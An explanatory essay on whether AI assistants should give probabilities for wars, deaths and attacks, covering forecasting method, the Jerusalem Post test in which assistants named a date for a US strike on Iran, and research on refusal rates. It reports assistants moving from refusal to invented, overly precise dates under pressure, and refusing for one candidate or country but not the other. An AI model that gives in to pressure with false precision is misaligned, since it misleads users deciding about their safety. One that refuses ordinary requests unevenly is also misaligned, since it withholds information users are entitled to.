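# Should AI assistants give numerical probabilities for wars, deaths and attacks?

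## What exactly is being asked, and what could an assistant answer?

A probability forecast is an estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that a stated event will happen within a stated period. Weather services publish these forecasts for rain, insurers calculate them for deaths, and members of public forecasting websites post them for wars, coups and elections. AI assistants, the general-purpose chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce one within seconds for almost any event a user names. People disagree about whether assistants should do so for wars, deaths and attacks.

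### The kinds of request

"Will there be a war over Taiwan next year?" is a question about a conflict between states. Governments, banks and academics study that conflict full time and publish their views, so an assistant has plenty to draw on and the user can check its answer against theirs.

A traveller who asks "Will there be an attack in the city I'm visiting in March?" is probably asking both whether an attack will happen there and whether they will be killed in one. Suppose a city of five million people suffers four attacks a year, which together kill fifty. In a given week, the chance of at least one attack somewhere in the city is about 7%, and the chance that a given person dies in one is about one in five million. Both figures are honest answers to the question as typed, but they support different decisions about the trip.

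A user might also ask about the death of a public figure, such as "Will the president die in office?" For death from old age, an assistant could start with life tables, which put the chance that an 80-year-old American man dies within a year at roughly 6%, and adjust for any publicly known illness. *Conflicts to Watch in 2026* (Stares, 2025), the Council on Foreign Relations' annual survey of conflict risks, leaves out the death of a specific leader, along with earthquakes and epidemics, as "inherently unpredictable". That description is too strong for old age but fits assassination better, since there are few comparable cases.

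"How long does my mother have?" usually follows a diagnosis. Doctors have survival statistics by disease, stage and age, and the person asking may need to make decisions about treatment, travel or a will. A question about a specific private person, such as "Will the man at number 12 die this year?", is very different. The assistant knows almost nothing about him beyond what the user supplies, he has no say in whether it answers, and the user's motive could be concern, money or a grudge.

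Last, a user may ask how likely a particular plan of violence is to succeed. In this case the person asking controls the event, so a probability gives them feedback on the plan. They can change a detail, ask again, and compare the two numbers.

### Seven answers to one prompt

An assistant asked the Taiwan question in December 2026 could answer in any of these ways. The figures only illustrate the form of each answer.

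| Form of answer | What an assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't estimate the chance of a war." |
| Hedge | "Tensions are high and the situation is hard to predict." |
| Verbal probability | "A war next year is unlikely." |
| Single number | "About 5%." |
| Range | "Somewhere between 3% and 10%." |
| Conditional forecast | "About 3% if talks continue, about 12% if they collapse." |
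| Pointer | "Forecasting sites and research institutes publish estimates of this." |

A hedge such as "hard to predict" is compatible with any probability, whereas a verbal probability such as "unlikely" at least rules out 80%. How much more it rules out depends on the reader, as a later section discusses. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US officials used a verbal probability in the autumn, judging an invasion before 2028 unlikely. An official who privately put the chance at 2% and another who put it at 25% could both have agreed with that judgement.

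An author can partly fix this by defining the words. Stares sent the Council's survey to about 15,000 officials, experts and academics, and about 620 replied. The survey defined three levels of likelihood: "high" for anything probable to highly likely, "moderate" for an even chance, and "low" for anything improbable to highly unlikely. Respondents rated the likelihood of a severe crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026 as moderate. But a respondent who thinks the probability is 30% has no obvious level to choose, so the "even chance" in the published results may include many lower estimates.

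An assistant could give a range. *Taiwan*, by the consultancy Continuum Economics, puts the probability of an invasion or full blockade of the island in 2027 at 5–10%. A range shows that the estimate is rough, but it doesn't specify what the ends mean, and a user who has to make a decision will probably use the midpoint.

A conditional forecast is more informative than a single number if the user can watch for the condition. *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, a forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities posted by its members, gives an invasion a 10% chance if China renounces force and 41% if it does not. Only 19 people contributed, so the figures deserve little weight. A Chinese government willing to renounce force would probably be less inclined to invade in the first place, so the 31-point gap does not mean that a renunciation would itself remove 31 points of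 risk.

Pointing the user to a forecasting site, which looks like the safest choice, sends them to people who keep records but leaves them to work out exactly what the forecast covers. On Manifold, where users bet play money, the market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* shows 32%. The market copies the outcome of a linked Metaculus question, and its creator defers to that question on whether a "massive, successful blockade" would count. A user who comes back with "32%" may not know which events it includes.

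### What counts as a war, and by when

Forecasters deal with this through resolution criteria, which define in advance what counts as the event happening. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) shows how detailed these must be. It covers the forces of Taiwan and China, including militia and police, and requires at least two deaths among them in total before 1 October 2026. Cyberattacks alone do not count. If a boat carries both militiamen and supposed fishermen, everyone aboard counts as a member of the forces. If nobody can establish who the dead were, an accusation by any UN member state other than China is enough.

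In January 2026 the crowd on that site put the chance at 16%. A few weeks earlier, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 1% that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. The two groups may not have disagreed, because they were answering different questions. A collision between patrol boats that drowned two sailors would count as a yes for the first question but not for the second, and the first also stayed open a few months longer.

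"War" can mean any exchange of fire that kills someone, but political scientists usually reserve the word for a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The probability must fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, because every conflict that reaches 1,000 deaths has also reached 100. Estimates also vary with the kind of coercion. Continuum Economics gives a 10–15% chance of a temporary quarantine of Taiwan by the Chinese coast guard in 2027, higher than its figure for an invasion or full blockade. Forecasters on the Metaculus page for *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) give a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and a 13% chance that China will control at least half of Taiwan by then.

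In a scenario from the German Marshall Fund (2026), Chinese ships and aircraft surround Taiwan after deadly clashes and try to quarantine its main ports. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die, American warships escort merchant vessels through, and both sides back down after several weeks. This would count as a war under Good Judgment Open's criteria, but a question about a full-scale invasion would resolve as "no". On the RAND question, the judges would have to argue about whether a quarantine is a blockade, and the Fund's own description uses both words. If an assistant answers "5%" without saying which of these questions it means, the user can't tell what event the probability refers to.

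The period a question covers matters as much. Metaculus has asked for years whether conflict between Taiwan and China would cause at least 100 deaths. Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the People's*, which has a deadline at the start of 2026, once showed a forecast of 10%. A later forecast for that question, shown beside Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic* (2021), was 1%. The forecast for the same threshold with a deadline of 2050 was 70%.

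To compare forecasts over different periods, one can convert them to annual chances. If the risk were the same every year, a 70% chance of conflict over the 24 years from 2026 to 2049 would need an annual chance of about 5%, because a 95% chance of no conflict each year leaves roughly a 30% chance of none over the whole period. Some forecasts that seem to disagree are compatible once converted. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* quotes the former White House adviser Matt Pottinger, who gave a "more than 50 per cent chance" of invasion within ten years. An even chance over ten years is just under 7% a year, which is within Continuum's range of 5–10% for 2027.

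The assumption of equal risk is rough. The Straits Times reports that US officials think China may consider force after Taiwan's 2028 election if the governing party wins again. If they are right, the risk could be higher in some later years than in 2027. Time phrases can also be ambiguous. A user who types "next year" in December may mean the calendar year or the coming twelve months, and "by 2028" can mean before that year begins or before it ends.

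Most forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases. China has not invaded Taiwan's main island in any of the 77 years since 1950. A forecast of zero would be foolish, so statisticians often use Laplace's correction, which adds one to the count of events and two to the count of years. That gives 1 in 79, or about 1.3% a year. If the question covers any serious exchange of fire, the battles over Taiwan's smaller islands in 1954–55 and 1958 alone make three years out of 77, or about 4%. The forecaster then adjusts the figure up or down for what is different now, such as the size of China's navy. Both the choice of comparison and the size of the adjustment take judgment, so two careful people can end up several percentage points apart.

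### How to score the number

Suppose the assistant says 5%, with proper criteria, and 2027 passes without a war. The usual way to score the forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. If war had broken out, it would have scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

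The good score does not show that 5% was right. A rival who said 30% would also have expected peace, giving a quiet year a 70% chance against the assistant's 95%, so peace only slightly favors the lower figure. War would favor the rival's figure by a factor of six, but events with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100%. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs also mentions a leaked memo that reported a "gut" feeling that the United States would be at war with China in 2025. That was wrong as a definite prediction, but nobody can score it as a probability because the memo's author did not give one.

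A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but many outcomes can. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events given a 20% probability will happen. The Council on Foreign Relations survey can be checked this way. Its respondents rated 28 of 30 possible conflicts as having at least an even chance of happening in 2026, so, taken literally, they should expect at least 14 of those 28 to happen.

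A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without identifying which events are more likely. Suppose five of 100 questions turn out yes. A forecaster who says 5% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), but hasn't distinguished the five from the rest. Another forecaster gives 50% to ten questions, including all five that turn out yes, and 0% to the other ninety. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.025. A third says 0% every time and scores 0.05, hardly worse than the first. When events are rare, a forecaster can get a respectable average score without ever predicting one, so such a score alone doesn't show that a model is "accurate" about wars.

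### The dispute

Those who want assistants to give numbers argue that doing so is more honest and more useful. If a model can form an estimate, a vague answer withholds it, and a family deciding whether to leave Taipei needs to know whether "unlikely" means 2% or 25%. Those who object fear that a number will frighten people, that it will help someone who means harm, or that "7%" will pass for a measurement when it is closer to a guess. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that talk of an invasion by 2027 distorts global priorities and causes unnecessary panic. But a number could also reassure people. The US diplomat Michael DeSombre thinks investors overestimate the chance of a conflict by next year, as Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reports, and a well-founded 5% would be good news for someone who already believes the chance is 50%.

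## What do assistants do now when asked about a coming war?

In late February 2026, as the United States built up forces in the Middle East, The Jerusalem Post asked Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to take all factors into account and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each assistant to narrow its answer. President Trump had given Iran 10 to 15 days from 19 February to make a deal, and talks were about to resume in Geneva. The Post published the results on 25 February.

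Claude at first refused to give a date, saying that nobody could know the day and that any date it gave would be made up. When pressed, it refused again and added that even the decision-makers didn't know yet. In a later exchange it switched to scenarios and gave a probability of 40–45% to the most likely one, a limited strike on Iranian nuclear and military sites followed by a pause and more diplomatic pressure. It described early to mid-March as the riskiest period. After one more prompt, it gave the date as Saturday 7 or Sunday 8 March.

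Gemini gave no date at first either, but it listed the events that could set off an attack, such as Iran's written reply and the end of Trump's deadline. In a later run with its research mode, it gave a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. It added that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, to make the most of stealth bombers and hide incoming cruise missiles from Iranian air defense crews.

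ChatGPT first gave 1 March, with the danger lasting until 6 March, then changed its answer to 3 March after a longer research run. Grok gave 28 February, tied to the outcome of the Geneva talks. In a later check, a newer version of Grok gave 28 February again, after a caveat that it couldn't predict the day with certainty.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The Jerusalem Post later reported that within minutes people online were saying Grok had predicted the date. The claim spread quickly on X, and news sites repeated it. Çıtak (2026), in *xAI’s Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*, compared Grok's correct date with wrong ones from Claude (7 or 8 March), Gemini (4–6 March) and ChatGPT (3 March). The summary under that headline leaves out ChatGPT's first answer, 1 March, which was only a day off.

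### How impressive was the hit?

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that on 25 February a well-informed observer had put the chance of an American attack within 30 days at 60% and had no reason to favor any particular day. The observer would then give each day a 2% chance.

The four assistants named eight distinct days: 28 February, 1 March, and every day from 3 to 8 March. At 2% a day, the chance that an attack would fall on one of them was 16%. A newspaper that ran the same exercise before many such crises would have a correct date to report about one time in six, even if every assistant picked its dates at random. Given that an attack did come within the 30 days, the chance that at least one assistant had named the right day rises to 8 in 30, or 27%.

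Treating every day as equally likely probably makes the correct guess look more surprising than it was. Trump's deadline fell between 1 and 6 March, the talks came just before it, and all four assistants were using the same public dates. If each of the eight named days were twice as likely as an average day, the chance that one of them would be correct would be 32%.

People singled out Grok only after its date proved right, and they would presumably have celebrated ChatGPT instead if the bombs had fallen on 1 March. If they had picked Grok in advance, the hit would be some evidence of skill, since luck alone would produce it only about 2% of the time. Grok gave the same date twice, but that adds little because a second run on much the same news isn't an independent forecast.

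Grok could not have worked out the date from the news either. An Israeli defense official told Reuters that planners had set it weeks in advance, so it was already a secret when the Post ran its test. A few people may have known it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of prices on the betting site Polymarket, cites reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in the hours before the attack, mostly by betting that a strike would happen by 28 February.

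Grok was also wrong about what would happen that day. It had forecast a limited American strike, but the United States and Israel attacked together, and by 3 March nine countries were involved in the fighting, according to the timeline in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of how models reason about the conflict. If the Post had written resolution criteria for "a limited US strike" beforehand, the judges might well have resolved the question as "no".

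### The likeliest day and the spread of days

The Post's prompt asked for a single day, which is a poor way to report uncertainty. Suppose 28 February was the most likely day, because the talks would be over by then, but had only a 4% chance. It would be the correct answer to "Which day is most likely?" but the attack would start on another day, or not at all, 96 times out of 100. A user who hears only the date can't tell whether the assistant gives it a 4% chance or is nearly sure.

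A forecaster who treats the date as a firm prediction should expect a poor Brier score, which measures forecast error. If the date has a 2% chance of being right, giving it 100% leads to an expected score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, compared with about 0.02 for giving it 2%.

An assistant could instead report how the probability is spread over time. Suppose someone in Tel Aviv has a flight out on 3 March and needs to know the chance of an attack before then. If the same 60% is spread evenly over the 30 days from 26 February, the chance is 10%. The assistant might write, "About 60% within 30 days and 10% before 3 March, with no single day above a few percent." This tells the traveller how much risk they would avoid by taking an earlier flight. An answer of "7 or 8 March" would have suggested that they had plenty of time to leave.

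Polymarket's traders were producing a spread of this kind a week before the attack, when 25 markets were still open on whether the United States would strike Iran, each with a different deadline. The later the deadline, the higher the estimated chance of a strike. *Whether Is Not When* found that traders expected a strike within the year but not by 28 February. The seven markets with deadlines before the attack were all priced below 50% and resolved as "no".

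The traders' view on 25 February ("probably this year, probably not this month") would have been a reasonable answer from an assistant that day, given what the public knew. It would have been more useful than any of the dates, although it would have looked foolish three days later.

### Refusing first, then guessing

Claude was right not to name a day, since nobody outside the planning could know it and any date would have been made up. But a user who stopped after the first or second reply would have learned nothing about whether an attack was a remote possibility or more likely than not. Claude could say something about that, and after further prompting it put one scenario alone at 40–45%. That figure was incomplete, since the Post reports no deadline attached to it. A better first reply would have declined to name a day and given a probability for a stated period.

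Claude gave an estimate only to someone who kept pushing after it refused. It eventually named a weekend in March, which was the kind of answer it had said would be invented.

All the assistants ended up giving narrow answers, and the Post concluded that they became more specific the harder it pushed, although events had become no clearer. A narrower claim is less probable than the broader one that contains it. On the even-spread assumption, an attack between 1 and 15 March had a 30% chance, and an attack on the weekend of 7–8 March had a 4% chance. Claude moved from the first kind of answer to the second, which made its forecast less than a seventh as likely to come true. Gemini's details about night-time bombing made its answer sound better informed, but they also made it less likely to be right, because an attack in the window might not begin at night.

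The exercise can't show how much of this was due to pressure. Some of the later answers came from research modes that read more news, or from a newer version of the model, and the Post did not repeat the conversations to see how much the answers vary by chance. Reading more news could justify a different date, but it is harder to see how it justified a more precise one. Reuters had already reported that the timing was unclear, and quoted a senior American official who did not expect all the forces to be in place until mid-March. A later section covers tests that separate pressure from new information.

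The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also lists the exercise in its register of AI problems. The entry, OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, classes it as an "AI Hazard" rather than an "AI Incident", meaning that nobody had come to harm but the answers could plausibly lead to misinformation or escalation if people misread or misused them. This classification deserves little weight, because an AI system wrote the text and the site warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The entry also gives the impression that several models refused at first, when only Claude did.

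### Asking for a probability instead

Assistants behave differently when the question asks for a probability. Li and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the news published before 27 February and asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory, requesting an analysis and then a probability. The models gave probabilities, but in such varied forms that two researchers had to read every response and extract the figures by hand.

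The researchers asked each question separately, and some of the answers were not very consistent with each other. The models generally treated the military buildup as a sign that strikes were close. But when asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy to force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash relied on reports of progress in Geneva and rated this as fairly likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it much lower, which was more consistent with its first answer. So two users of the same assistant could get different ideas of the danger depending on whether they asked about war or peace.

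The widest comparison for a war much further off is an informal poll by Opper, a software vendor. *Can you estimate what is the probability of World War-scale or larger* asked 50 models to choose, from a fixed set of ranges, the chance of a conflict with at least 100 million direct or indirect casualties by the end of the century. The last column below converts each range into a constant annual chance over 74 years.

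| Chance by 2100 | Models choosing it | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 1 | up to 0.014% |
| 1–2% | 3 | 0.014–0.027% |
| 2–4% | 2 | 0.027–0.055% |
| 4–8% | 22 | 0.055–0.11% |
| 8–16% | 19 | 0.11–0.24% |
| 16–32% | 3 | 0.24–0.52% |

Every model chose a range, and 41 of the 50 chose one of two neighboring ranges. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the models learned from overlapping text and many of them cited nuclear deterrence, economic interdependence and great-power rivalry in nearly the same order. The two ranges are also in the middle of the options, and a model with no real view might well choose the middle.

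The models' reasons sometimes don't support their answers. Two related models, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro, both relied on a statistical estimate of about an 18% chance of a war twice as deadly as the Second World War by 2100. Sonar Reasoning Pro answered 16–32%, which fits that estimate. Sonar Pro's explanation said the true figure should be a little higher than 18%, but its answer was 4–8%. GPT-5.4 appears in the list three times, twice with an answer of 4–8% and once with 8–16%, so a user could get an answer twice as high by asking again.

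Opper also ran an open debate between four models, *Will world war happen soon by calculation*, with no ranges to choose from. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 gave no number, answering that no calculation could reliably predict such a war. Yet both had picked a range in the 50-model poll, for a war much further in the future and presumably no easier to predict. They could evidently produce an estimate, but whether they gave the user one depended on how the question was asked.

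In the debate, Claude Opus 4 estimated the annual chance of a world war at 0.5–2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro adopted that figure after reading the other answers, though it had seen only another model's description of data and no new data itself. The site then announced that all four models agreed, but they agreed only in not expecting a world war soon.

Claude Opus 4's two answers are hard to compare because the poll required 100 million casualties and the debate left "world war" undefined. In the debate, the model gave an annual chance of 0.5–2%, which compounds to between 31% and 78% over 74 years. In the poll, it chose 8–16% for the rest of the century. The 31% figure is compatible with the poll answer if between a quarter and a half of world wars would be that deadly. A user who saw both numbers without the definitions couldn't tell that they might be compatible.

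### How often do assistants refuse?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often current assistants refuse, hedge or give a number when ordinary users ask about wars, deaths or attacks. Researchers have tested models on thousands of forecasting questions, but they usually prompt the models for a number they can score. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training and testing models on live questions, includes the instruction "Do not refuse to make a prediction" in its prompt. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a similar system, uses a prompt that warns the model it will lose points for "reflexive hedging." Such tests can measure accuracy, but not how a model would have responded without these instructions.

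The best available figures are for models that are now old. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 questions, using 38 prompts. The questions covered conflict, economics, weather, elections and other topics, and one asked whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. Almost all the prompts asked for a percentage. GPT-4o refused 4.3% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 3.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.8% and Llama 3.1 405B 0.8%. The researchers did not report separate rates for conflict questions, so refusals could be much more common for those questions.

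One of the 38 prompts told the models not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't make one. That instruction led them to refuse in about 159 of 400 attempts, which made up 38% of all refusals. Under the other 37 prompts, the same models refused the same questions less than 2% of the time. Developers usually give their assistants standing instructions that the user doesn't see, so the refusal rate in a consumer app could be quite different from the rate in a study like this.

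A model's answer can also be noncommittal even when it includes a number. In the same experiment the forecasts clustered around 50%, and under the plainest prompt they were on average only 13 percentage points away from it. A forecast near 50% was sensible for some questions, such as whether an interest rate would be higher a week later, but it wouldn't be for most questions about wars. Where the base rate of invasion is 2% a year, a 50% forecast is alarming, even though it may look neutral.

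Newer models may refuse less. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence, and counted any reply without a usable choice as a refusal. Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series almost never refused, and expressed doubt by stating lower confidence. But the questions had known answers, and many of the other models' refusals were about copyright. A model that states its confidence in a factual answer might still refuse to estimate the probability of a massacre.

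Models can also refuse one question while answering another that is nearly identical. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 American presidential election, asked models to predict what percentage of voters would view each candidate favorably. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, refused for Kamala Harris but answered for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect that developers had added safeguards against election misinformation, but that alone would not explain why the model refused for only one candidate.

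Some models also treat countries unequally. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models whose weights anyone can download 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime such as aggression against another, then swapped the two countries' names and compared the answers. For some of the models, much of the unequal treatment came from refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. The tasks were legal analysis, not forecasting. If forecasting questions produce the same pattern, a user who asks whether country A will attack country B could get a number, while a user across the border who asks the reverse gets a refusal. The second user may take the refusal to mean that the idea is absurd or that the assistant is hiding something.

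## Can an event that happens only once have a meaningful probability?

A war over Taiwan in 2027 will either happen or not, and nobody can rerun the year a hundred times to see how often it does. Some economists and statisticians conclude that a probability such as 5% means little for such an event, however carefully an assistant defines the war and the deadline.

### The case against any number

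John Maynard Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. By contrast, he considered life expectancy "only slightly uncertain" and the weather moderately so.

The economist Frank Knight had drawn a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting faces a risk and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A champagne maker who launches a new kind of drink has no near-identical launches to count, so the outcome is uncertain in Knight's sense.

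Keynes thought life expectancy was close to calculable even though each person dies only once, so his complaint about war can't just be that it is a single event. An insurer can count millions of similar people, but there aren't millions of similar cases from which to estimate the chance of a European war. In a chapter on forecasting unique events, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the estimate depends on which cases one compares it with.

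Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a newer version of the objection in posts for a forecasting course in autumn 2026. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), he argues that the error bars on a forecast depend on a chain of modeling choices that nobody can verify, and that no second set of error bars can cover the chance that the model is wrong. An assistant's estimate of 5% is even harder to check, since there may be no explicit model to inspect.

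Recht (2026), in *Qualitative Forecasts*, adds that nobody can assign a probability to a story they never imagined. This objection is strong against forecasts of a particular scenario, such as Grok's prediction of a limited American strike on Iran. It is weaker against base rates, which make some allowance for surprise because the historical record includes wars that surprised everyone.

### Probability as a degree of belief

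The usual reply is that the 5% describes the forecaster's confidence and need not be a frequency. In *Matters of Degree*, Recht (2026) explains these two meanings of probability, which he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. One is a frequency, such as the share of marbles in an urn that are red, which anyone can check by counting. The other is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, such as that it will rain on Sunday. Both follow the same mathematical rules, although it is less obvious why beliefs should.

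One reason is that people who bet on inconsistent beliefs can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to war next year and an 80% chance to no war. A bookmaker could sell them a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if there is a war, and another for 80 cents that pays $1 if there isn't. They would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not there is a war.

Their Brier score is also worse than it could be, whether or not war comes. Lowering both figures by five points, to 25% and 75%, would reduce their total squared error from 1.13 to 1.125 if war came and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it did not.

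Consistency doesn't make a belief accurate. Someone who gives war a 1% chance and peace 99% is as consistent as someone who gives them 60% and 40%.

### Does refusing a number avoid the bet?

Defenders of numbers often argue that everyone has a probability in practice, even people who refuse to state one. Suppose a family in Taipei is deciding whether to spend next year abroad. Leaving would cost them the equivalent of $20,000, and being in Taipei during a war would be as bad for them as losing $400,000. Leaving is worth it if the chance of war is above 5%, so if they stay, they are acting as though the chance is below 5%.

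Keynes accepted much of this. He wrote that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had multiplied each outcome by its probability. He said they do this by assuming that the present will continue and by copying what most others believe. These conventions, he argued, can collapse suddenly. An assistant's estimate could easily be such a convention, since the model learned from what other people wrote.

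But the family's choice shows only whether they think the chance is above or below 5%, and only if the costs are right. A family that believes the chance is 20% might still stay because they care more about home than the $400,000 figure reflects.

People's choices also don't always fit a single probability. In a case the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn when red wins, which suggests they think the second is less than half red. They would also rather bet on the first when black wins, which suggests they think the second is more than half red. A bookmaker can't necessarily exploit them, because they can refuse both bets on the unknown urn.

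A person can act sensibly without a precise number in mind, but still has to judge whether the risk is high enough to act on. The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, is too strong. In the comments, someone who defends using numbers agrees that one can reasonably discount an estimate when the evidence for it is weak.

The argument also applies more to the family than to the assistant. An assistant that refuses to give a probability isn't betting on anything, but the family must still compare the risk with 5%, using other information that may come from news headlines.

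### What the forecasting tournaments found

If Keynes was right that "we simply do not know", nobody should be consistently better than anyone else at estimating the probability of one-off events. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, in effect tested this between 2011 and 2015 with forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by pooling volunteers' estimates and giving more weight to volunteers with better records.

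*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The average Brier score was 0.153, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, which is easy to beat. If a fifth of the questions resolved as "yes", anyone who said 20% every time would score 0.16.

The differences between groups are better evidence. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, and some to an hour of training in base rates and common biases. Trained teams scored 0.136, and untrained people working alone scored 0.189. Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters". They averaged 0.093 and generally stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

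Friedman and colleagues then measured how much accuracy forecasters would lose by using words instead of numbers. They grouped the forecasts into the levels that common expressions distinguish, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its level, and scored them again. With two levels, every forecast below 50% became 25%. Two levels correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

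| Levels | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official US intelligence phrases | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three (low, moderate, high confidence) | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two ("we judge that") | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is still good but more than 150 times as high. The superforecasters' median loss with two levels was 142%.

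The top row gives weaker support for using numbers than people who cite the study tend to suggest. On a question where the group scored 0.153, a 0.7% loss is about 0.001. For most forecasters, seven well-defined phrases were nearly as good as percentages. But those phrases had published numerical ranges, which an assistant's "unlikely" does not, and the researchers assumed that readers would interpret them perfectly.

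For wars, low probabilities matter most. Superforecasters' estimates between 0 and 14% became 86% less accurate on average when the researchers rounded them all to about 7%. Across all forecasters, the same rounding slightly improved the median score. The difference between 2% and 7% was therefore informative in very good forecasters' estimates but often noise in other people's. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, which would put them among the very good forecasters. The next section examines whether that holds for wars, attacks and deaths.

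Superforecasters could, on average, reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, and three quarters of all forecasts in the tournaments were multiples of five or ten. An assistant that answers "37.4%" claims more precision than anyone in the tournaments demonstrated.

### Can a good record be empty?

Recht (2026) argues in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that forecasters can earn good scores by bookkeeping. Suppose the events to which a forecaster gave 30% have happened 40% of the time so far. The forecaster can improve this record by adjusting later forecasts, without learning anything about what causes wars. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms that correct for past mistakes in this way, so that their forecasts do well on a chosen measure whatever happens.

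This is correct for calibration. Foster and Hart (2022) agree that calibration can't identify an expert, since anyone can achieve it, and recommend the Brier score instead. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. This is why the two perfectly calibrated forecasters in the first section's example could get such different scores.

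Recht thinks that forecasters can game the Brier score too. But bookkeeping can guarantee only a score close to that of the best rule in a fixed set, and if none of those rules separates dangerous months from quiet ones, the score will still be poor. A traveller choosing a flight mostly needs a forecaster who can tell those months apart, even one who doesn't understand why wars start. Understanding matters more when circumstances change and the old patterns stop working.

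As an alternative, *Beyond the Forecast* (Recht, 2026) recommends imagining what could go wrong and planning how to respond. The family in Taipei could pack documents and agree on a meeting place without any probability, but they would still have to decide whether to leave this month. Recht also says that a sense of how often earthquakes happen helps people set building policy, even though nobody can predict the date of the next one. That sense of frequency is a rough probability, which he seems willing to use.

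### Where the objection keeps its force

In the tournaments, people made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer periods in their data, but caution that they can't say whether their findings hold for forecasts several years ahead. Nobody can score Metaculus's 70% forecast of a deadly conflict over Taiwan by 2050 until the conflict happens or 2050 arrives, so the forecasters get little feedback.

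Very small probabilities are hard to check even over short periods. If one model gives each attack in a set a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%, about 300 questions would have to resolve as "no" before the 1% model looked clearly wrong. This is only true if the attacks are independent, and one crisis can set off several. The Brier score barely distinguishes the two forecasts, because when an attack doesn't happen they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Precision of sets of forecasts* points out that the effect of rounding depends on the scoring rule.

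Sometimes people can't agree on what to count. Consider the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war in a given year. Nobody did in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so Laplace's correction gives 1 in 82, or 1.2%. Starting the count in 1945 nearly doubles the estimate, to 2 in 83, or 2.4%, and there are good arguments for both starting years. A forecaster could also count crises instead of years and get a different estimate.

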